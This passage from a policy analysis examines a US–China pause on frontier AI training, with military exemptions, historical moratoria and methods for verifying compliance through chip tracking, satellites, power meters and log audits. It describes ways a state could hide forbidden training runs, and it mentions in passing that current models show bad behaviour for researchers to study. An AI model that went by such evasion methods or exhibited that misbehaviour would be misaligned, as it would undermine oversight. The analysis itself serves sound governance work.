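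If both countries stopped, neither would have to expect a sudden shift like this. If only the United States stopped, China's leaders would have less to fear, but American leaders would grow more worried as China caught up and passed them. Even a joint pause could become tense in its later stages, because a government with five months to respond to cheating might decide that bombing a data centre was quicker than restarting its own research. These predictions are untested because no pause has lasted long enough.

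### Standards and testing

Some people argue that a pause would also interrupt the work that makes AI safer. At the hearing where Rounds spoke, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, said that stopping development would also stop work on ethical standards and policies. He told the senators it was "unclear how we would use that pause". Josh Lospinoso, who runs the cybersecurity company Shift5, added that adversaries would continue and the United States would give up its leadership on norms. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, shared these concerns, but he had a commercial reason to oppose a pause because Palantir sells AI software to the Pentagon.

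Matheny's first claim doesn't follow from a halt to training. AISI and CAISI test finished models and could keep doing so while nobody trained a larger one. OpenAI stopped parts of its work twice in 2026 and used the time to improve security.

His doubt about how people would use the time is more convincing. Amodei made a similar point about the 2023 letter, noting that some dangers appear only in more capable models. This matters less for the models of 2026, which have already given researchers plenty of bad behaviour to study, but it would eventually limit research during a very long pause. Governments might also waste the time, since they tend to put off difficult work when nothing seems urgent.

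Lospinoso's argument applies to a country that stops alone. If both leading countries stopped, neither could gain influence over standards by pushing ahead, and they would have to agree on some standards to make the pause work. Countries outside the agreement could continue. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and train it further, including the Russian army, which Sherman also worried about. But going far beyond today's best models would take many more chips than a few fine-tuning runs do.

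### A pause with military exemptions

If the United States and China both exempted their armed forces from a pause, neither would disarm, which would answer the objection from Sherman, Rounds and Stanley. But a joint pause would lose most of its security benefits, because both militaries could keep racing to develop AI. Each government would still have reasons to rush testing and to fear a sudden loss of power.

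Monitoring would help much less than in Gan's model, because a huge training run that an inspector found in a military data centre would be legal. At least for military AI, the two countries would be back in the race, which is worth 1.0 to each of them in the model, while their companies bore the cost of stopping.

The exemption would probably also favour the United States, which is a reason for China to refuse it. Military developers don't publish papers or let the public query their models, so China would learn less from American work. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. China would have to rely more on spying or on its own research, for which it has fewer good chips.

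## What did armed forces do under earlier moratoria?

Armed forces have responded to earlier halts in different ways. When the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, both kept their existing weapons and could still design new ones. After the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. When developed countries stopped making halons, a group of firefighting gases, their armed forces kept using stored gas while they looked for substitutes.

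| | Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Biological Weapons Convention, from 1972 | Halon phase-out, from 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did existing military use continue? | Yes, weapons stayed in service | The US had already given up its weapons; the Soviet Union kept its programme | Yes, from stored and recycled gas |
| Did development continue? | Yes, without full tests | Yes, secretly, in the Soviet Union | Mainly of substitutes |
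| Who could tell? | Anyone with the right instruments, for large tests in the air; nobody for certain, for small ones underground | Very few outsiders before 1989 | Governments reported production and trade, but not military use |
| What made the difference? | No treaty bound either side, so each could resume when it chose | No inspections, and a convincing civilian cover | Large stocks, workable substitutes and little to gain from cheating |

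### The nuclear test moratorium

By the late 1950s, many people feared fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear tests scatter. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while the three countries negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, then stopped too.

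The United States and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing without signing an agreement. In December 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing as long as it gave notice. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that the Soviet Union would not test again unless the West did.

The halt applied only to test explosions. American laboratories developed some 30 new weapons that they could not fully test, according to Time's *The Atom*. In June 1959, calculations at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, suggested that several weapons already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives at a single point. These explosives surround the weapon's core and have to go off evenly to squeeze it, so setting them off at one point should not cause a nuclear explosion.

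Normally the designers would have checked with a nuclear test. Instead, according to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), they set off the explosives around a core with too little uranium or plutonium for a chain reaction, then repeated the experiment with slightly more material each time. Eisenhower secretly approved this after the Atomic Energy Commission promised that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and officials ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments, and the largest released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of explosive. Few outsiders knew about them until Eisenhower's science adviser published his memoir in 1976.

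The experiments helped designers work out which versions would be safe, but could not show whether those versions would still explode as intended. For one weapon, the laboratory had a safer design that it had tested before the moratorium. Another weapon had no tested alternative, so its introduction had to wait until after testing resumed. Similarly, an army that found a serious flaw in a frozen AI model could go back to an older model, but it might not be allowed to train a better one.

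The exemption for laboratory experiments also grew. On 7 August 1961, President John F. Kennedy approved raising the limit to one ton, according to the State Department's document list *August 1961*. That was about 2,000 times the original limit of one pound. The moratorium ended less than four weeks later.

The United States was badly prepared to resume testing in the Pacific. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes how officials convinced themselves that they would never test in the atmosphere again. The Army had 1,000 people at the Pacific test site on Eniwetok atoll at the end of 1958, and 20 a year later. In August 1959, the government dissolved the scientific group that had organised overseas tests for more than ten years. Ogle, who had helped run those tests, thought this was possibly the most damaging decision of the moratorium.

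The Nevada test site was better prepared because other projects kept its staff and contractors busy. Some of these projects studied how to detect secret underground tests, and in June 1961 officials charged preparations for new weapons tests to this detection programme. By the end of the moratorium, Nevada had eight or ten places ready for full-scale underground explosions. In an AI pause, a laboratory allowed to train models for safety research could similarly stay ready to resume other work.

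Unlike their Soviet counterparts, American officials also had to worry about publicity. In the summer of 1961, they put off drilling new test holes because they saw no way to do it without drawing attention. In July, reporters toured the Nevada site and wrote about its tunnels.

Khrushchev decided that same month to resume testing, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. On 26 July he told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that Soviet scientists wanted tests for a 100-megaton bomb. He said he had told the scientists that the Americans might start testing first and "thereby help us", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

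The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and began two days later. It set off 45 bombs in 65 days, including the largest ever exploded. Preparations for so many tests had probably begun before July. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American officials learned of the announcement through intelligence channels before it was broadcast. This gave them time to draft a statement but not to prepare tests.

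They were even less sure about what had happened during the moratorium. In theory, a bomb in a large underground cavity could shake the ground up to 300 times less than one packed tightly into rock. American scientists tested this with conventional explosives in salt and found the theory roughly correct. In August 1961, the CIA's director agreed with a panel of scientists that the available intelligence could not show whether the Soviets had tested in secret, according to notes on a letter by the Pentagon official Harold Brown.

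The United States resumed underground testing in mid-September, about two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but could not test in the atmosphere until spring 1962. Politics caused part of that delay, and Ogle doubts that keeping Eniwetok ready would have allowed earlier atmospheric tests.

The Soviet tests had military value. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. But the State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*, from January 1962, concluded that Soviet designers would need more tests to match American technology in one class of light weapons. Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading Soviet designers, had told Khrushchev that resuming tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security, but he then helped prepare them.

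The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the moratorium may have postponed many tests instead of preventing them. It collapsed during a crisis over Berlin, and Khrushchev defended the tests to India's prime minister as a response to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). The four months' notice that Finke suggests for leaving an AI agreement would have given the United States time to prepare only if Khrushchev had respected it.

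### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines, and it has no inspectors. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969.

The Soviet Union began a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and the work continued under Russia into at least the 1990s. The defence ministry had five sites. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. They belonged to the Academy of Sciences,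 the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

This cover was convincing because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a satellite picture of a factory could not show which it was making. Doubt remained even after anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about the cause until the 1990s.

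In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. His book *Biohazard* describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. It is a participant's memoir, but other defectors and later historians support its main claim that the programme was huge.

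By then the Soviet Union had hidden most of the programme for 17 years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers among the ways to detect forbidden AI development. Pasechnik's case shows that a single insider can reveal a great deal, but that many years can pass before one comes forward.

The lack of inspections made cheating easy for both countries, but only the Soviet Union cheated. The American government had decided before the treaty that it could manage without biological weapons, while the Soviet government evidently still wanted them. In an AI pause, governments that expected to win wars with a better model would have a similar reason to cheat.

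### Halons

Halons put out fires quickly by interrupting the chemical reactions in a flame. Halon 1301 is especially useful in tanks because it can stop an explosive fire in a fraction of a second at concentrations the crew can briefly breathe. Armed forces also installed it in aircraft and ships. But halons destroy ozone, and a tonne of halon 1301 destroys about ten times as much as a tonne of CFC-11, once a common industrial gas.

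Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries stopped producing halons at the end of 1993, and developing countries had until 2010. The treaty restricts production and trade but lets each country decide whether to allow the use of existing halon. Armed forces therefore did not need an exemption to keep using their stocks.

A country that wanted to produce more halon after the deadline needed permission from the other members. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety or critical for society, that no acceptable substitute existed, and that stored or recycled halon would not be enough. The last condition was hard to meet while many old fire extinguishers still contained recyclable halon.

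The US Defense Department set up a halon reserve for its most important equipment, partly by recovering the gas from systems it no longer needed. The European Union went further than the treaty and banned most uses of halon, but it exempted a list of critical ones, including some in military vehicles, ships and aircraft. Some of these exemptions run until 2040.

Military demand for halon fell as armed forces released less of it in tests and training, and engineers designed new equipment to use less of it or none. For example, the US Navy chose water mist for the engine rooms of its San Antonio-class ships. Older tanks and aircraft have been harder to convert because substitutes are usually heavier or bulkier. The size of the fall worldwide is uncertain because the treaty does not require governments to report how much halon their armed forces use.

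The halt in halon production worked partly because existing stocks gave engineers decades to find substitutes. It also helped that governments had little reason to make halon secretly, since no army expected better fire extinguishers to give it a decisive advantage in war.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Armed forces use up halon when they release it, but they can copy a model's weights to a thousand computers and still have the original. A halt to AI development would therefore not leave them with a shrinking stock of models for which they had to find substitutes.

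A model would be much harder to get rid of than a weapon because it can be copied. Inspectors who watch a government destroy a missile know that the missile is gone, but if they watched staff delete a model, they would not know whether other copies existed.

The nuclear moratorium also allowed more development than a halt to training would. A bomb designer could work for three years without a test and finish with a new design, although nobody would know how well it worked. An AI developer can't produce a new large model without training it. But unless the agreement also banned such work, researchers could still improve their algorithms and collect data during the pause, then train a much better model as soon as it ended.

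AI development could probably restart quickly after a pause. The US government let its Pacific test site at Eniwetok run down because it was nearly useless without nuclear tests. Data centres, by contrast, would keep running existing models during a pause, and their owners would have commercial reasons to maintain them. A country would therefore be less likely to be caught as unprepared as the United States was in the Pacific. But a country that wanted to cheat would also need less time to prepare.

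There was little civilian demand for nuclear tests or biological weapons, whereas companies and armed forces often use the same AI models. Finke argues that AI poses the kind of danger associated with nuclear and biological weapons, while restricting it would require the kind of economic sacrifices that environmental agreements do. Governments would therefore face more pressure from businesses to end a pause than Eisenhower faced to resume testing. They could also hide military work more easily among civilian work. The Soviet Union had to disguise weapons laboratories as medical and agricultural institutes, but a government could train a model for its army in an ordinary commercial data centre, and the army might want the same model that a company sells to its other customers.

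A frontier training run is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory because it needs a large data centre, while the laboratory can fit inside an ordinary research institute. This advantage would shrink during a long pause if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

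## Could a rival check that a military was complying?

A rival could probably find a large secret data centre, and inspectors could easily count the chips in one that a military had declared. They would find it much harder to prove what those chips were doing without seeing the military's secrets. This problem matters mainly for an international agreement. A company that pauses alone has made no promises to foreign governments, and a government could enforce a national law with its own inspectors.

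Under an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to find undeclared data centres, check how declared ones used their chips, and distinguish permitted military work from forbidden training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) review the available methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and point out that a government that wanted to cheat would choose whatever its rivals were least likely to detect. Excellent satellite monitoring would therefore be of little use if an army could cheat in a building that inspectors visited every week.

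### Finding undeclared data centres

Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Nobody has tested these judgements in a search. The table also lists the power each cluster would need.

| H100-equivalents | Power needed | How hard to find | When monitoring should begin | Most useful methods for foreign inspectors |
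|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easy | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, informants |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably findable | Day 1 | The same, plus watching the black market |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Uncertain | Day 10 | Sales records, the black market, informants; satellites help a little |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Hard below this size | Day 100 | Sales records, the black market, informants |

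The timetable looks optimistic for clusters of 1,000 because it relies heavily on governments to find and report the clusters in their own countries. That should work for a university's cluster but not for one the government wants to hide.

Tracking chips may be easier than searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips because few companies make them and because one training run could be split across several small data centres.

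The draft agreement would put inspectors in chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each new chip until it was in a declared data centre. Governments would also have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. They would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that a ministry could not report working chips as broken and install them somewhere else.

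Chips that are already in use are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range so wide that the records must be poor. If a country had 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, they would still miss 20,000 chips, twice as many as in the second row of the table.

A secret government project would probably have bought its chips from an ordinary supplier, which gives investigators somewhere to start. But Wasil and colleagues point out that an army can stay out of customs records by using older or domestically made chips. China makes some of its own AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Nvidia's sales records.

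Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Commercial ones can pick out objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the heat that chips give off. Private analysts can use such pictures too, as the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, did to find new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. But Wasil and colleagues warn that a government could hide a data centre by putting it underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water.

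A very large data centre also needs high-voltage power lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. A government could bury them, but this would take a long time and satellites could spot the construction. It would be easier to hide the data centre at a site that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter. Wasil and colleagues mention that a data centre could also be hidden inside a power station.

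None of this helps much with a cluster of 1,000 chips, because the 1.4 megawatts it draws is easy to hide on a large military base. Inspectors would have to rely more on informants, such as the technicians who installed the cooling. The draft would require governments to protect informants from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and treat as void any contract that forbade them to talk.

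Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite three informants who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the American investment bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million. But someone who reports a secret military project to a rival country risks a long prison sentence or worse, and may feel like a traitor. A government can also keep the team small and stop its members from contacting inspectors. Regular face-to-face interviews would give staff a chance to talk, although the Soviet biological programme shows that it can take many years before an insider does.

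If inspectors suspected a building, they could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. Under the draft, the host government would have to let them in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, they could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. Staff would have time to wipe the data, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s fills about 125 heavy servers, which would be hard to remove unnoticed.

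Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of the executive council. This is a serious weakness, because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own bases. The host government would also have to approve the individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but the convention is stricter, since its council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority. Even so, no government asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation would have been embarrassing.

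Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a government's refusal to cooperate, such as blocking an inspection, as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do with nuclear weapons. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, used intelligence from member states to demand a special inspection in North Korea. The demand exposed the problem but did not solve it, because North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

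### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centres immediately. They would visit each site, check the serial numbers and leave cameras to make sure nobody removed anything. To find out how the chips were being used, they would also need an account of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). The owner would log every job, and inspectors would confirm as many as they could. The site would pass if the unconfirmed chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

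Some evidence could come from the chips. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only if its basic software has an approved digital signature. Another, confidential computing, lets the chip process data in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, and produce a signed statement of which program it is running. Together, these features could produce a reliable log of the chip's work. But both governments would have to trust the chip's maker. The Pentagon would be unlikely to rely on logs from a Huawei chip, and the Chinese army might suspect that Nvidia's chips contained a backdoor.

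A chip can also help prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could use it in another machine to fake the location. In late 2025 Nvidia built software that could estimate which country a chip was in from such delays. It might help against smugglers, but installing it was optional, so an army could leave it off.

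On-chip methods that could withstand a capable government are probably years away. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that they would take another two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress over the previous year. Adding them to existing chips could take another one or two years.

Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so inspectors can compare it with the declared job. A power meter or another sensor records how hard the chips are working. Scher and Thiergart favour a design called FlexHEG, in which a secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a sealed case. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with, and the case can destroy the chip if someone tries to open it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version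 in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

A simpler option is to slow down the links between chips. When many chips train one model, they must repeatedly combine their proposed changes to its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of changes takes 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a cable that carries 10 megabytes a second would take almost four hours, and training involves thousands of such exchanges. The same cable could carry more than a million words of text every second, which is plenty for answering questions.

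Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could set this up with small changes to existing equipment, without seeing any of the owner's code. The main risk is that researchers find ways to train with fewer exchanges between groups, so the draft would restrict research into such methods.

Inspectors can test a log by re-running some of the jobs in it. If they use the same model, input and random numbers, they should get the same output, apart from small rounding differences between chips. They would also have to estimate how long each job should take, because a cheat could log a ten-minute job as taking an hour. The re-runs would have to take place in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the material, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

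Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a government would have to evade all six to cheat without being caught.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Some versions are common in ordinary cybersecurity, but states could probably get round them | Chip makers may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing |
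| Network taps | Need development, though some could be fitted to existing chips | Need trusted data centres for analysis; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Need development, though they could be fitted to existing chips | Technical problems remain; small violations could hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start now | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
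| Interviews with staff | Need little preparation | Depend on whether staff can lie undetected; governments could abuse lie detectors |
| National intelligence | Countries already do this and need no permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings; success is uncertain |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but wrote that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Their working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, so the table shows informed opinion about what might work. The three layers that are nearly ready all depend on people, whom a military can control better than anything else. It can choose staff for loyalty, limit what each of them knows and punish anyone who talks.

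If inspectors could not get enough assurance from their methods, the draft would require the owner to switch off the chips. An intelligence agency would probably find this unacceptable in a crisis.

### Telling permitted work from forbidden training

The draft would let a defence ministry run its existing models as much as it liked and fine-tune them within limits. Fine-tuning uses the same chips and much of the same software as a large training run. Inspectors could tell the two apart mainly by the total amount of computing, so they would have to keep a running total for months.

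A ministry could try to split a forbidden training run into small ones. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would together come close to the upper threshold of 10^24, and none would need approval. To catch this, inspectors would have to know whether each run started from the weights the last one produced.

Inspectors could check compliance using a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from it. If the defence ministry recorded a hash of the weights before and after every run, inspectors could see which runs had trained the same model. Hashes would also reveal reinforcement learning, which can otherwise look like ordinary use, but not a model that the ministry had never declared.

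A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would cause more conflict. The ministry would have to give the agreement's technical body supervised access to all the training data and code. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They could not take any data away. The technical body could ask for a copy of the model, but other governments would not receive it. The body would have to share everything else it learned with the American and Chinese governments.

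An army would probably keep any training on secret data below 10^22 FLOP to avoid all this.

Inspectors may also need to know what existing models are used for. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that AI models could not yet speed up AI research much, so checking for forbidden training seemed sufficient. By June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code. An army could use a permitted model to write better training software without changing any weights, and inspectors would have to read the model's output to notice.

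### Why military sites are the hardest

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan cites their argument but leaves this security risk out of his own model, which includes only the resources that monitoring uses. Including the risk would have increased the burden of monitoring on each country, so the agreement would have stopped being worthwhile sooner.

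Suppose American inspectors want to know whether a Chinese army data centre is training a new model. Reading its logs may also show them which American messages China has intercepted, but if China hides the logs, they can't rule out training. The two governments can only make a deal if some level of access would let the inspectors rule out training without exposing the army's secrets, and there may be no such level.

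Even basic information could be sensitive. A general might see the draft's register as a list of targets, because it would contain the location of every large cluster, and a separate article would allow governments to sabotage or bomb the AI hardware of a country that was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues present having chips in a few known places as an advantage, because it makes them easier to disable.

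Power readings could also give away military plans. Peak daily use of Maven rose more than fortyfold during the war with Iran. If use had started to climb before the first strike, a foreign inspector with live power readings from Maven's data centres might have noticed.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the difficulty of such agreements depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look is likely to expose other secrets. AI has both problems, because the same model and chips can summarise a company's contracts or an enemy's messages, and armed forces use them for tasks ranging from targeting to office work.

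A pause that limited all large training runs would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors would only have to decide whether a run was too big. If military runs were exempt, inspectors would also have to decide whether each run was military or civilian.

### Inspections under earlier treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union found ways to inspect each other's military sites without seeing everything. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some, but they could not enter the factory. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could similarly look for chips coming in or out and measure its electricity, heat and network traffic, but that would not be enough to tell them what the chips were doing.

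Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a more precise check under the same treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but had different arrangements of warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off, which revealed little beyond whether a missile was banned.

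Inspectors can detect a nuclear warhead by the neutrons it gives off, which a government can't stop. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has a comparable way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors of a pause could more easily work out how much training had taken place, because they could measure chips, power and time. But a government can schedule its computing to make training look like something else.

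The START treaty of 1991 is a precedent for sharing logs. Each side gave the other almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. Inspectors also made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years.

Governments have declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The convention lets a government protect unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection, for example by covering equipment and logging off computers. This is reasonable in a chemical plant, where inspectors are looking for tanks and traces of poison, but it could defeat the inspection of a data centre, where inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves.

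The IAEA has the most experience of continuous monitoring. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear sites, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But these are mostly civilian sites in countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers do not let it inspect their weapons laboratories. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. The best precedents for inspecting a rival's military sites therefore come from treaties that are no longer in force.

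### Ways to protect military secrets

The draft agreement would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automatic checks. This might persuade an intelligence agency to accept the agreement, but it would also make those sites the obvious place for a government to hide a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could seem unfair and weaken the agreement. Limiting the number of chips at lightly inspected sites would reduce the danger of a hidden run, because a small cluster can do only a limited amount of training.

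Automatic checks could also protect secrets at sites with full inspections. A sealed device could read the logs, compare them with the limits and report only whether the site had complied, much as the neutron detector did for missiles. Both governments would have to approve its design and software, because the inspected country would need to be sure that it revealed nothing else and the rival that nobody could fool it. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough to run such checks against a well-resourced government.

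Governments could also keep AI chips away from military bases. START similarly banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites so that inspectors could tell the two apart more easily. The draft asks governments only to avoid keeping AI chips in the same buildings as other computers, and Scher and colleagues do not consider even that strictly necessary. If a ministry put its data centre outside the base, inspectors could visit it without seeing aircraft or weapons. Some classified work already runs in data centres that cloud companies own.

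Moving the chips would not hide the documents stored on them, and it would make the base depend on a cable that an enemy could cut. Ships and field headquarters would still need their own computers, but many of these could be too small to require inspection under the draft.

### A declared cluster of 1,000 chips

Suppose a defence ministry declares a cluster of 1,000 H100s and says it uses the cluster to translate and summarise intelligence. The cluster could reach the draft's upper threshold in about 12 days, using roughly 278,000 chip-hours. It has 8.76 million chip-hours available in a year, so a forbidden run would take up only 3.2% of them.

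The account of chip-hours would therefore have to be very accurate. If inspectors could explain 95% of the year's work, the remaining 5% would still be more than enough for a forbidden run. Post-training an older model up to the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP would take 0.3% of the year. This cluster is also smaller than the scale Baker and colleagues considered, which was thousands of chips working for several months.

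Re-running a sample of the work would be more promising. Suppose the ministry's log has an entry for each of the 8,760 hours in the year, and 278 of them are false because the chips were secretly training a model. If re-running an entry always shows whether it is false, the chance that inspectors who pick 72 entries at random will find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − 278/8,760)^72 ≈ 0.90

Inspectors would need to re-run only 12 entries for a 32% chance of detecting a violation, which is the minimum chance in Gan's model. Re-running 72 entries would take 72,000 chip-hours, or 30 days on a trusted cluster of 100 H100s. Inspectors would have to spread the checks over the year so that findings came before the other country's response window closed.

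The 72 entries are less than 1% of the year's work, but they could include thousands of intercepted messages. The ministry would probably agree to the re-running only if an automatic system did it and no foreign inspector saw the messages.

Slowing the links between groups of chips would stop the 1,000 chips from training one model together, but a single group of 128 could still reach the upper threshold in about 90 days. A group of 16 would take two years. Sixteen H100s have just enough memory to run a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight, so the ministry could still use very large models, though less efficiently.

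| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and visits | Whether all 1,000 chips are still there | What they are doing; an undeclared cluster elsewhere |
| Satellites | The building and its cooling equipment, if they are above ground | The work inside; a similar cluster hidden on a large base |
| Power meters | How busy the chips are, and perhaps that an operation is coming | Whether a steady load is translation or training |
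| On-chip logs | Which programs ran and for how long | Training by someone who can tamper with the chips |
| Network taps | The heavy exchange of data that is typical of training | Training on chips whose links have no tap |
| Slow links | Nothing directly, but they stop the chips from training as one cluster | A slower run inside one group |
| Re-running a sample | False entries among those that inspectors pick | False entries that they don't pick |
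| Informants and interviews | An order to cheat, or a second cluster | A small team that keeps quiet |
| Challenge inspection | Whether a suspected second site contains chips | Sites that nobody suspects; data that staff have wiped |

An undeclared second cluster of the same size would be harder to find. The equipment at the declared site would not detect it, and satellites would help only a little. Inspectors would have to notice from sales records that chips were missing, or hear about the cluster from someone who worked there.

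A rival might tolerate this uncertainty for a while. A thousand H100s could break the draft's limit but would need about 16 years to match the largest published training run. The rival could therefore accept light checks on small intelligence clusters and insist on strict ones for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. That compromise would become riskier as algorithms improved.
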